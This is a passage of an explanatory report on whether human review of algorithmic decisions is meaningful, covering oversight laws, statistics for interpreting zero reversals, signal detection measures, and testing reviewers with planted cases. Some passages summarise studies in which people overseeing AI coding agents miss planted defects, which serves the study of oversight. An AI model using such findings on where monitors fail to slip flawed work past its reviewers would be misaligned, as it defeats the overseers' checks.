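| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and the ability to override | Main high-risk duties delayed to December 2027 | Not required, though developers must document their assessment of the oversight measures |
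| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful" involvement | Automated-decision rules in force since February 2026 | Not required |
| California privacy regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of the case and authority to change the result | Rules took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply | Not required |
| California SB 1120 | Licensed physician or other competent professional | In force since January 2025 | Not required for reviewers, but insurers must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes |
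| Arizona HB 2175 | Medical director who uses independent judgement | In force since July 2026 | Not required |

California's SB 1120 comes closest to requiring outcome data, and it also lets regulators inspect the software. But an insurer could show that its algorithm is usually right without showing that its doctors notice when it's wrong. Cigna's doctors had the right licences and the formal power to overrule the algorithm, yet they signed refusals in an average of 1.2 seconds.

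State laws like these also leave out many patients, because states generally can't regulate how Medicare Advantage insurers decide on coverage. A federal rule already requires a physician or another suitable professional to review those insurers' medical denials before they go out. Patients still won four in five of their appeals in 2024. Even allowing for appeals that contained new documents, this suggests that many unsound denials get through despite the required review.

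A legislature could write an outcome requirement without setting an override rate. It could require organisations to have independent experts re-examine a random sample of reviewed decisions each year, and to publish how many mistakes the reviewers caught and missed. A minimum override rate would be worse, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of how far staff rely on the software, and says regulators urgently need standard measures of how well oversight works.

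### Does a duty to review protect bad algorithms?

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks laws requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents on such oversight, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems, and Washington State permits some government uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions get meaningful human review.

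Green reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He then argues that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person, who may have had little chance of preventing it.

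The second step depends on what the agency would have done without the policy. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, adding a poor reviewer may do little harm. If public opposition would have stopped the agency, promising a reviewer could get a bad system approved. Green shows that many policies make human oversight a condition for using an algorithm. This fits his argument but doesn't establish how many systems agencies would otherwise have abandoned.

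He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then have to let the public review the justification and win approval through a democratic process before using the algorithm. He doesn't want to ban governments from using algorithms or to let algorithms decide alone.

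This standard would be demanding. In the field trial of the Public Safety Assessment, seeing the score did not significantly change how often judges were wrong, so on that evidence Green would not let courts use it. Poland's profiling tool would presumably also have failed if anyone had examined its formula before job centres began using it.

One reply to Green is that the law can improve reviews instead of giving up on them. The EDPS shares Green's worry about legitimising defective systems and also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, but it adds better training, more time and protection for staff who disagree. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to design oversight on the assumption that reviewers may be biased or mistaken. Organisations would publish tests of how well their reviewers perform, and affected people could go to court. Whether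 this answers Green depends on how much such measures help in practice, and there is still little evidence on that.

Courts can also refuse to accept a sham review, as one did in the Uber case. Uber said it had humans in the process, but the court found that this made no difference for three of the four drivers. Those drivers needed a union, a lawyer and an appeal, though, and they won years after losing their accounts. A company that expects few people to get that far may still find a symbolic reviewer worthwhile.

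Approval before deployment also can't deal with every individual mistake. A committee could study the software at Dana's insurer for months without learning that her husband had died. Someone has to look at her case and hear from her. Green criticises the use of people to check an algorithm's output at the moment it appears, not appeals, so his proposal doesn't conflict with giving Dana an appeal. The agency or insurer would still have to show that the person who hears it can recognise a mistake.

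## Does a review that never reverses prove that nobody is reviewing?

A reviewer who never changes a decision may still be checking carefully, because all the decisions may have been right. Suppose software gets 1 decision in 200 wrong and a reviewer checks 50 of them. There is a 78% chance that all 50 are right, in which case a perfect reviewer would change nothing. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, therefore goes too far in arguing that a person who never overrides a machine "whose measured error rate is non-zero is not reviewing". A long run without changes can still be strong evidence that nobody is checking, but only if we know roughly how many of the decisions were wrong.

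### Why might a reviewer change nothing?

A reviewer may never reverse a decision because the software is so accurate, or she sees so few cases, that no wrong decision reaches her, or because someone has already corrected the mistakes. Candidates for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors take to get a licence, can pay for a recheck of their score. No recheck has ever changed a score, according to USMLE's *Scoring & Score Reporting*. The organisers credit their quality checks, which include scoring the exams on independent systems in parallel.

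*Exam glitch erroneously fails some medical students* (Croasdale, 2005) reported that a software bug wrongly failed 38 of about 8,000 candidates in the clinical skills test in early 2005. The software had assigned scores for note-taking to the wrong people. Staff found the problem during a quality control check and corrected the results, so the recheck process had still never changed a score.

However, the recheck is done by a separate computer system, which recalculates the score from the candidate's recorded responses. Nobody looks at the questions or answers again, so the recheck can catch only some kinds of mistake. If a question was badly worded, recalculating would presumably give the same score. The record is good evidence that the calculations are right, but weaker evidence that every candidate got the result they deserved.

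A human reviewer can also have no way of seeing an error, as with the death of Dana's husband. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, the ICO warns that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer has only the data that the software used, and suggests that reviewers could talk to the person concerned.

A reviewer who never reverses a decision may still be working hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an AI agent's programming work, distinguishes behavioural oversight, which means looking for evidence beyond the agent's first output, from effective oversight, which means finding and dealing with a defect the researchers had planted. Someone who reads every page but misses every mistake shows behavioural oversight without effective oversight. Her work still counts as reviewing, but it doesn't help anyone who received a wrong decision.

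Other reviewers notice a mistake but leave it because they fear trouble, as the Polish clerks did, or lack the power to correct it, as the Spanish police did. The ICO says that policies and training alone can't give reviewers the authority and confidence to override the algorithm.

### No reversals, or no appeals?

A reviewer may also reverse nothing because nobody appealed. US insurers have to publish only percentages, not counts, so an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none, as KFF points out. The lowest average KFF found for a large insurer was 16%, so this ambiguity is more likely to matter for small plans with few appeals.

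Even a true zero means little if there were few appeals. An insurer that rejected all three of its appeals would report a reversal rate of 0%, but an insurer that normally reverses 63% of denials would still reject three in a row about 5% of the time. Rounding can also produce a zero, since one reversal in 400 appeals is 0.25%, which rounds to 0%.

CMS's template for the 2027 reporting period, published in July 2026, describes the counts as "expected" but still doesn't require them. CMS's proposed rule would require them, along with the number of requests that remained denied after an appeal. Readers could then tell an insurer that had rejected 400 appeals from one that had received none.

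Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a drug trial doesn't mention a side effect, because it is often unclear whether no patient had it or nobody reported it. For this reason, *Meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical studies with antisense oligonucleotide therapies* left such trials out when calculating how common that side effect was. An appeals table should likewise treat an insurer with no appeals as missing data.

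An absence of appeals doesn't show that people are satisfied, either. Ahn (2026) notes in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that some may be afraid to object.

Sometimes a low number of reversals is inevitable. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals are wrong, but lets users appeal only 2% of them. Even if every removal were wrong and every appeal succeeded, the platform would reverse only 2% of its removals and seem to have kept its promise. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, recommends checking in advance for cases like this and reporting their results as uninformative rather than clean.

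### How likely is a run of zeros?

Once we know how many cases a reviewer decided, we can calculate how surprising it is that she changed none. Let *p* be the error rate among the decisions that reach her, *d* her detection rate and *f* her false-reversal rate. She can reverse a decision because it is wrong and she catches the mistake, or because it is right and she changes it anyway. The chance that she reverses any one decision is therefore

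*q* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If the cases are independent, the chance that she reverses none of *n* decisions is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and the reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Then *q* is 5% × 80%, or 4%. She has a 13% chance of reversing nothing in 50 cases (0.96^50) and a 1.7% chance in 100. The same calculation works for overrides by a first-line reviewer.

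We can also work backwards from a zero to the values of *q* that could plausibly have produced it. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would give a zero less than 5% of the time. At the limit, (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule but adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, which for appeals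 means asking about *d*.

### Four hundred appeals and no reversals

An insurer decides 400 appeals and rejects them all. By the rule of three, *q* is below 3/400, or about 0.75%. Whether this is alarming depends on how many of the 400 decisions were wrong.

Suppose independent auditors find that 10% were wrong. Since *p* × *d* can't be larger than *q*, the detection rate must be below 0.75% ÷ 10%, or about 7.5%. Counting the errors directly gives the same limit, because the reviewers corrected none of the 40 wrong decisions they saw, and 3/40 is 7.5%. Some reviewers may have read every file, but the process gives almost no protection against wrong decisions.

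Now suppose the auditors conclude that the insurer gets only 0.5% of such decisions wrong. A batch of 400 would contain two errors on average, but about 13% of batches would contain none, and even a perfect reviewer would reverse nothing in those. A batch with no reversals is therefore only weak evidence against the insurer's reviewers.

The auditors' estimate is also uncertain. If they find 10 errors in a random sample of 100 decisions, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. If the true rate is 5%, the limit on the detection rate doubles to 15%.

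A larger sample wouldn't help if the auditors make the same mistakes as the people they are checking. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform's software, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misapply a policy in the same way. The auditors will then find few errors, and the reviewers' low reversal rate will seem justified. An insurer that wants to know whether its reviewers are right never to reverse a decision should hire auditors who didn't learn the coverage rules from the insurer.

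### How quickly does a zero become suspicious?

The table shows the chance that a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and never changes a correct decision will change nothing at all.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | After 50 cases | After 100 cases | After 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82% | 67% | 20% |
| 1% | 67% | 45% | 4% |
| 5% | 13% | 1.7% | Under 0.001% |

If 5% of decisions are wrong, 100 cases without a reversal raise serious doubts about the reviewer. But we would expect a good reviewer to produce the same record two times out of three if only 0.5% are wrong.

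In Poland, about half the clerks never changed a profile. If every clerk had profiled 234 people, the average caseload, and had the same 0.58% chance of changing each profile, about 26% would have changed none by luck. So some of these clerks may have been no more deferential than their colleagues. But luck probably doesn't explain all of them, unless many clerks profiled far fewer people than average.

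The chance that a reviewer who changes nothing is good depends partly on how common bad reviewers are, so it isn't the same as the 1.7% chance that a good reviewer would change nothing. Suppose 10% of reviewers approve everything, the other 90% catch 80% of errors, and 5% of decisions are wrong. If a reviewer has changed nothing in 50 cases, there is a 46% chance that she approves everything. After 100 cases, the chance is 87%. If half of all reviewers approved everything, these figures would be 89% and 98%.

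*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using this kind of background information whenever something could have happened but hasn't yet. It also warns that an upper limit seems cautious but can distort later calculations. An insurer that expects 40,000 appeals and uses the upper limit of 0.75% as its reversal rate would plan for 300 reversals, although it has never made one.

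Epidemiologists use the same reasoning to decide whether a disease has disappeared. To prove it, they would have to test every individual with a perfect test, according to *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Instead, they choose a level of infection that would matter and calculate how likely they were to miss it. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies this method to polio in Nigeria. The assumed level of infection corresponds to *p* and the sensitivity of the surveillance to *d*. The study sets the false-positive rate to zero because health workers follow up every positive result to confirm it.

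When tests have shown that a reviewer catches most errors, a lack of reversals is evidence that the decisions were mostly right. If she catches 80% of errors and changes nothing in 100 cases, the rule of three puts the reversal rate *q* below 3%. Dividing by 0.8 puts the error rate below about 4%.

Appeals differ from polio surveillance in that reviewers sometimes reverse correct decisions. A reviewer with a false-reversal rate of 2% would make about two reversals in 100 cases even if every decision was right. Vets have a similar problem with tests that flag healthy animals. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes one method in which they accept a certain number of positive results instead of insisting on none.

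### When 400 cases are really 20

The formula treats every case as a separate chance of a reversal, but real cases often share a cause. Suppose 400 patients appeal refusals that all rest on the same coverage rule, and the reviewer believes she must apply it. If the insurer has misread the rule, all 400 refusals are wrong, but she will uphold every one. The 3/400 limit doesn't apply, because she has in effect made a single decision that would have reversed either all of the refusals or none.

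Most groups of cases are less alike than that. Statisticians measure the similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, *r*, which is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all have the same outcome. *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of a Pharmacovigilance Study*, which deals with giving medicine to whole communities, warns that ignoring such groups can produce spurious results. With groups of *m* cases each, a rough correction is to replace *n* with

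*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 20 reviewers decide 20 appeals each and *r* is 0.2, the 400 appeals carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. The limit on *q* rises from 0.75% to 3.6%. If 10% of the decisions are wrong, the limit on the detection rate rises from 7.5% to 36%, so we could no longer say that these reviewers miss nearly every wrong decision. If *r* is 1, the 400 appeals carry only as much information as 20 independent ones.

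Software and reviewers may also struggle with the same cases. Suppose half of an insurer's files are ordinary and half are unusual. The software gets 2% of the ordinary files wrong and 18% of the unusual ones, or 10% overall. The reviewer misses 20% of the errors in ordinary files and 80% of those in unusual files. She therefore misses errors in 7.4% of all files, because most of the errors are in the unusual files. Simply averaging her two miss rates to 50% would put the figure at 5%.

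The extra 2.4 percentage points are the covariance of the software's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate. Ghanem uses this measure to explain why a second check often adds less protection than it seems to. It also affects how we interpret a record of zero reversals. The reviewer catches 26% of the errors she actually receives, not 50%. If we assumed 50%, we would calculate only an 8% chance that she would change nothing in 50 cases, instead of the real 27%, and might conclude that she wasn't checking.

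### The same count from different reviewers

However many appeals we count, the reversal rate alone can't distinguish a reviewer who misses most errors from one who sees few errors and catches them. Suppose one reviewer sees decisions of which 10% are wrong and catches 5% of the errors, while another sees decisions of which 0.5% are wrong and catches them all. If neither changes correct decisions, both reverse 0.5% of cases, and both have a 13% chance of reversing nothing in 400. To tell them apart, we need to estimate *p* from a random sample of decisions or measure *d* by testing the reviewers.

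Zero reversals do set an upper limit on *f*. If most of the 400 refusals were right and the reviewers reversed none, they must rarely reverse correct refusals. That would reassure an insurer worried about paying for unnecessary care, but it doesn't help patients who were wrongly refused.

Reversals don't prove that anyone is reviewing, either. If 5% of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a careful reviewer who catches 80% of the errors would make about 40 reversals, as would a reviewer who reverses 4% of cases at random. All of the careful reviewer's reversals would correct mistakes, compared with about two of the random reviewer's.

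A large number of reversals can, however, show that too many of the original decisions were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that makes a million removals, aims to get no more than 3% wrong and reverses 47,000 on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals restored posts that had been correctly removed, for instance as a goodwill gesture. This holds regardless of who chose to appeal. Zero reversals wouldn't show that the platform had met its target, because it could get that result by rejecting every appeal.

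A reviewer can also be too suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests language models, not people, as reviewers. When the models also saw a detailed record of the steps behind the work, the share of flawed work they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of correct work they flagged as wrong rose from 39% to 60%. A reviewer with the same rates wouldn't be a rubber stamp, but if 5% of decisions were wrong, it would change 62 of every 100 decisions, and 57 of those changes would be mistakes.

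## How can a reviewer be tested with cases whose right answer is known?

An organisation can measure how many mistakes a reviewer catches by planting test cases in her ordinary work, or by asking independent experts to decide some of her past cases again without seeing the outcome. Airports routinely plant test cases, and researchers have done so in a hospital. Their experience suggests that planting cases works if they look real and are too rare to change how the reviewer behaves.

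### Planting cases in ordinary work

Karin, an invented reviewer at a benefits agency, decides about 4,000 appeals a year from people whose payments the agency's software has stopped. The agency prepares 200 seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer. The software's decision is wrong in 60 of them and correct in the other 140.

The agency can create a wrong decision by changing one fact in a sound case. For example, it can spread a worker's wages over weeks when he had no job, as Michigan's agency did. It can also reuse old cases that a court reversed. Three outside experts then decide each case separately, and the agency keeps only the cases they all agree on. This makes the answers reliable but removes borderline cases, so the test measures how well Karin handles clear ones.

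*If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) shows how to make test cases with known answers realistic. The researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the routine work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital over nine months. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 50 of the patients, and the other 50 had stayed free of it for at least two years. Radiologists had overlooked some of the cancers on the original scans. The researchers gave every case a fictitious name and a plausible history, and no radiologist reported recognising a test.

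The researchers also kept the test results out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers said it was a test. The benefits agency would have to intercept Karin's decisions on planted cases before any letter or payment went out. It should invent the claimants, because an error planted in a real person's file might stay there after the test. It should also give Karin fewer ordinary cases, since 200 planted cases would otherwise add 5% to her workload and delay real appeals.

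An invented claimant can't answer the phone, so the test would underrate a reviewer who finds mistakes by calling people. A staff member could play the claimant in some cases.

By the end of the year, Karin has reversed 12 of the 60 wrong decisions, a detection rate of 20%. Because 60 cases is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 32%. She has also reversed 7 of the 140 sound decisions, a false-reversal rate of 5%, with an interval from 2% to 10%. She reversed wrong decisions four times as often as sound ones, a gap that chance would rarely produce, so she isn't just rubber-stamping decisions, though she missed 48 of the 60 wrong ones.

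Sixty wrong cases are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 20% of mistakes from one who catches 60%, but not from one who catches 30%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 240. An agency that can't plant that many for each reviewer can pool results across a team, as Evans and colleagues did because each radiologist saw only about eight test cases. The pooled rate describes the team and may hide a very poor reviewer.

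### Can't she see the mistakes, or won't she act on them?

Karin may have missed 48 mistakes because the decisions looked fine to her, or she may have doubted the decisions and let them stand anyway. Signal detection theory can distinguish these explanations. It assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with some amount of doubt, and that she reverses the decision if her doubt exceeds a threshold. Wrong decisions raise more doubt on average, but some look convincing and some correct decisions look odd, so no threshold perfectly separates wrong decisions from correct ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring an AI system in these terms.

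The theory describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity, or *d′*, is how much more doubt wrong decisions raise in her than sound ones, on average, measured in standard deviations. If it is zero, she can't tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is how far her threshold for reversing is from the midpoint between the two averages. It is positive if she needs strong evidence to reverse and negative if she reverses readily.

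We can calculate both from her detection rate *H* and her false-reversal rate *F*, using formulas that appear in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(20%) is −0.84 and *z*(5%) is −1.64. Karin's *d′* is −0.84 + 1.64, or about 0.80, and her *c* is (0.84 + 1.64) / 2, or about 1.24.

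The table compares her with two other reviewers who also catch 20% of mistakes. The last two columns show what each would do with a neutral threshold, where *c* is zero.

| Reviewer | Sound decisions reversed | *d′* | *c* | Mistakes caught at neutral threshold | Sound decisions reversed at neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karin | 5% | 0.80 | 1.24 | 66% | 34% |
| Someone who reverses at random | 20% | 0 | 0.84 | 50% | 50% |
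| Someone perceptive but reluctant | 0.1% | 2.25 | 1.97 | 87% | 13% |

The perceptive reviewer mainly needs to feel free to act on her doubts. Karin is reluctant to reverse decisions too, but encouraging her to do it more often would also make her reverse a third of the sound ones. She first has to get better at telling sound decisions from wrong ones.

Karin may have a low *d′* because she didn't look hard enough, rather than because she lacks the ability. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts that each had one planted wrong figure. They caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may behave differently, but Karin might need more time per case instead of more training.

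Her *d′* is also uncertain. Sampling error alone gives a range from about 0.3 to 1.3, and the formula assumes that doubt varies as much among wrong decisions as among sound ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found evidence against that assumption. They told 31 airport security screeners to be more suspicious for half of a test. Among the 21 who complied, detection of familiar weapons rose from 79% to 90%, and false alarms rose from 9% to 25%. Under the assumption, a change in threshold alone would have left *d′* the same, but *d′* fell from 2.25 to 2.01.

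A likely reason is that some hidden weapons are obvious and others are very hard to see, so they vary more than harmless bags do. Wrong benefit decisions may vary in the same way. Sterchi and colleagues recommend calculating a second measure that allows for this:

*d*ₐ = √(2 / (1 + *s*²)) × [*z*(*H*) − *s* × *z*(*F*)]

Here *s* is the spread of doubt among harmless items divided by the spread among targets, and they suggest setting it to 0.5. Karin's sensitivity would then be about zero instead of 0.80. Zero is probably too low, because they expect *s* to be closer to 1 when sensitivity is low. But we can't determine the right value of *s* from one detection rate and one false-reversal rate.

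### Measuring someone who reverses nothing

Karin's colleagues Jonas and Petra decide the same 200 seeded cases and reverse none, so their detection and false-reversal rates are both zero. Since *z*(0) is −∞, *d′* is −∞ − (−∞), which is undefined.

Researchers often avoid infinite values by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). For Jonas and Petra, this gives a *d′* of 0.29, but only because the test has more sound cases than wrong ones. With 140 wrong cases and 60 sound ones, the same correction would give −0.29.

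A better solution is to ask reviewers to rate how likely the original decision is to be wrong before they decide each case. The agency can then treat each rating as a possible threshold for reversal and count how many cases each reviewer would have reversed at that threshold.

| Rating at or above | Jonas: wrong cases | Jonas: sound cases | Petra: wrong cases | Petra: sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
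| Some doubt | 80% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| More likely wrong than right | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Almost certainly wrong | 30% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Jonas can see many of the mistakes. At the middle rating his *d′* is about 1.5, while Petra's is zero. We can also compare them without assuming anything about how doubt varies. If we pick one wrong and one sound case at random, and count ties as half, there is about an 81% chance that Jonas gave the wrong case the higher rating. For Petra the chance is 50%, the same as guessing. Jonas upheld even the decisions he thought were almost certainly wrong, so the agency should find out what stops him from reversing them, such as a rule or fear of his manager.

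Reviewers should give the rating before they decide, because they might otherwise adjust it to fit the decision. Managers shouldn't see individual ratings, since a written record that Jonas doubted a decision he upheld could get him into trouble. Some people also give every case the same rating. In a second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues, one of 124 screeners chose the highest confidence for every image, which made that screener's ratings useless.

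### Fake bombs at the airport

Many airports test screeners on the job. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' luggage and records how often the screener notices them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that, at many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

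At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of these fictional threats. But when 51 screeners examined 600 of the images, they judged 34% unrealistic, either because the picture looked artificial or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

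The 88% therefore probably overstates the share of real threats the screeners would catch. Individual screeners' scores may still show which of them are better, since those who catch more fictional threats also do better on a certification test.

If the agency always plants the same kind of wage error in its seeded appeals, reviewers will learn to look for it. Sterchi and colleagues found that screeners caught 79% of weapons they knew from training but only 58% of unfamiliar ones. The agency should vary its seeded errors and base them on mistakes that courts or auditors have found in real cases.

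After the test, whoever runs it can ask reviewers which cases they thought were planted, and recalculate the detection rate without the ones they recognised. Planting some cases where the original decision was correct also helps, because a reviewer who spots a test still won't know whether to reverse the decision.

Planted errors can also be so hard that nobody could find them from the file, which would make a careful reviewer look careless. The agency should therefore publish detection rates by type of error instead of a single figure.

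### Why reviewers miss rare mistakes

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among experts. When the planted mammograms were mixed into routine work, where about 1% of patients had cancer, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in them. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers in the laboratory. The radiologists knew the laboratory session was an experiment, which may also have affected how they read the images.

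People seem to miss rare targets more often mainly because they demand more evidence when they expect to find nothing. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity didn't reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects.

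Searchers may also miss rare targets for other reasons. They look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that their attention drifts. If that is right, telling Karin to reverse more readily wouldn't help with the cases she has barely read.

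The agency should also spread out the seeded cases so that wrong decisions stay rare. If Karin received all 200 in one week, 30% of them would be wrong, and she would probably become more alert than usual. If the agency instead adds about four a week, and 5% of her ordinary cases are wrong, the overall share of wrong cases rises only to about 6%, so the result should be closer to her normal performance.

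An agency could plant many more wrong cases to keep reviewers alert. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this idea with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells online. A third of the images had known answers, and people learned after each of those whether they had been right. Of the remaining images, 20% showed a cancerous cell. When the share of cancerous cells among the known images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

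People learn from feedback how often targets occur. If nearly all of it confirms that nothing was wrong, they expect nothing to be wrong next time, whereas they expect more targets if half of it reveals one. The result above therefore need not conflict with Caruso and colleagues, who found that feedback after every case makes the effect of rarity larger.

Wolfe and colleagues tried several other remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, seeding test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Seeded cases are therefore better established as a way to measure reviewers than to improve them.

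### Trials with people overseeing AI

*Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. Some of its work contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they did a good job is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

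Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The agent's work also contained a defect in two-thirds of the tasks. If people miss more mistakes when mistakes are rare, they might do worse with an agent that is usually right.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have led to more fixes, since fixing a defect itself takes time.

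In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) also found that people checking AI agents missed small but important errors. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. An organisation that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the display a success.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used planted mistakes to study deference to AI. The researchers gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told some that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. According to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, and they were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if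 they thought it came from AI.

In the Dutch experiments, civil servants showed no such extra deference to algorithms, so the effect may depend on the task or on how people feel about AI at the time. Karin's agency could test for it by presenting half of the seeded decisions as the software's and half as a colleague's.

### Deciding upheld cases again

Seeded cases show how Karin handles the mistakes the agency thought to plant. To learn about the real mistakes she misses, the agency can use blind re-decision, in which someone decides the same file again without seeing the earlier outcome.

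In her 4,000 real appeals, Karin upheld the software's decision 3,770 times and reversed it 230 times. The agency draws a random sample of 200 upheld cases and mixes in the 230 reversed ones, because experts who received only upheld cases could guess the outcome. It removes names, the software's decision and Karin's notes. Two outside experts then decide separately whether each person should have been paid.

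Hiding the outcome matters because hindsight can make a mistake look obvious. When researchers re-read earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer, their estimates of the share of cancers that radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%. Evans and colleagues attribute some of this variation to whether the person re-reading the scan knew about the diagnosis.

Suppose both experts conclude that 10 of the 200 sampled decisions that Karin upheld, or 5%, were wrong. At that rate, she missed about 190 mistakes among all 3,770 decisions she upheld. The experts also agree that 40 of her 230 reversals corrected a mistake. She therefore caught 40 of about 230 mistakes (190 missed plus 40 corrected), or 18%. Because the sample of upheld decisions is small, this estimate has a range of about 11% to 28%.

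She caught 20% of the planted errors, so there is no sign that they were much easier or harder to catch than real ones. If she had caught 60% of the planted errors and 18% of the real ones, the agency should have distrusted its seeded cases. Both methods would still miss a mistake that leaves no trace in the file, such as a death that nobody recorded.

Blind re-decision needs many files when mistakes are rare. If 1% of upheld decisions are wrong, experts must examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and about 6,000 to find 60. Planting 60 errors takes much less work, but only a sample of real decisions can show whether Petra, who reverses nothing, has any mistakes to catch.

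These cases affect real people's payments, so the agency should correct any mistake the experts find. It should also promise in advance not to take money back from people whose successful appeals the experts consider undeserved. Otherwise, a test of the reviewer would become a new decision about the claimants, who had no chance to respond.

### What if the experts disagree?

The experts' answers are also judgements, and the result can depend on how the agency combines them. Suppose two experts each consider 20 of the 200 upheld decisions wrong, but only 10 decisions are on both lists. They then agree on 180 cases, considering 10 wrong and 170 sound.

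Agreement of 90% sounds impressive, but two experts who each picked 20 files at random would agree about 82% of the time, because most files would end up in neither pile. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

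Kappa can be higher even when the experts agree less often, because it corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is usually lower when there are several categories and none dominates. In *Looks Fine to Me*, two researchers classified what participants had asked the AI agent and how they had tested its code. The researchers agreed 75% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63 on a version that gives partial credit for near agreement.

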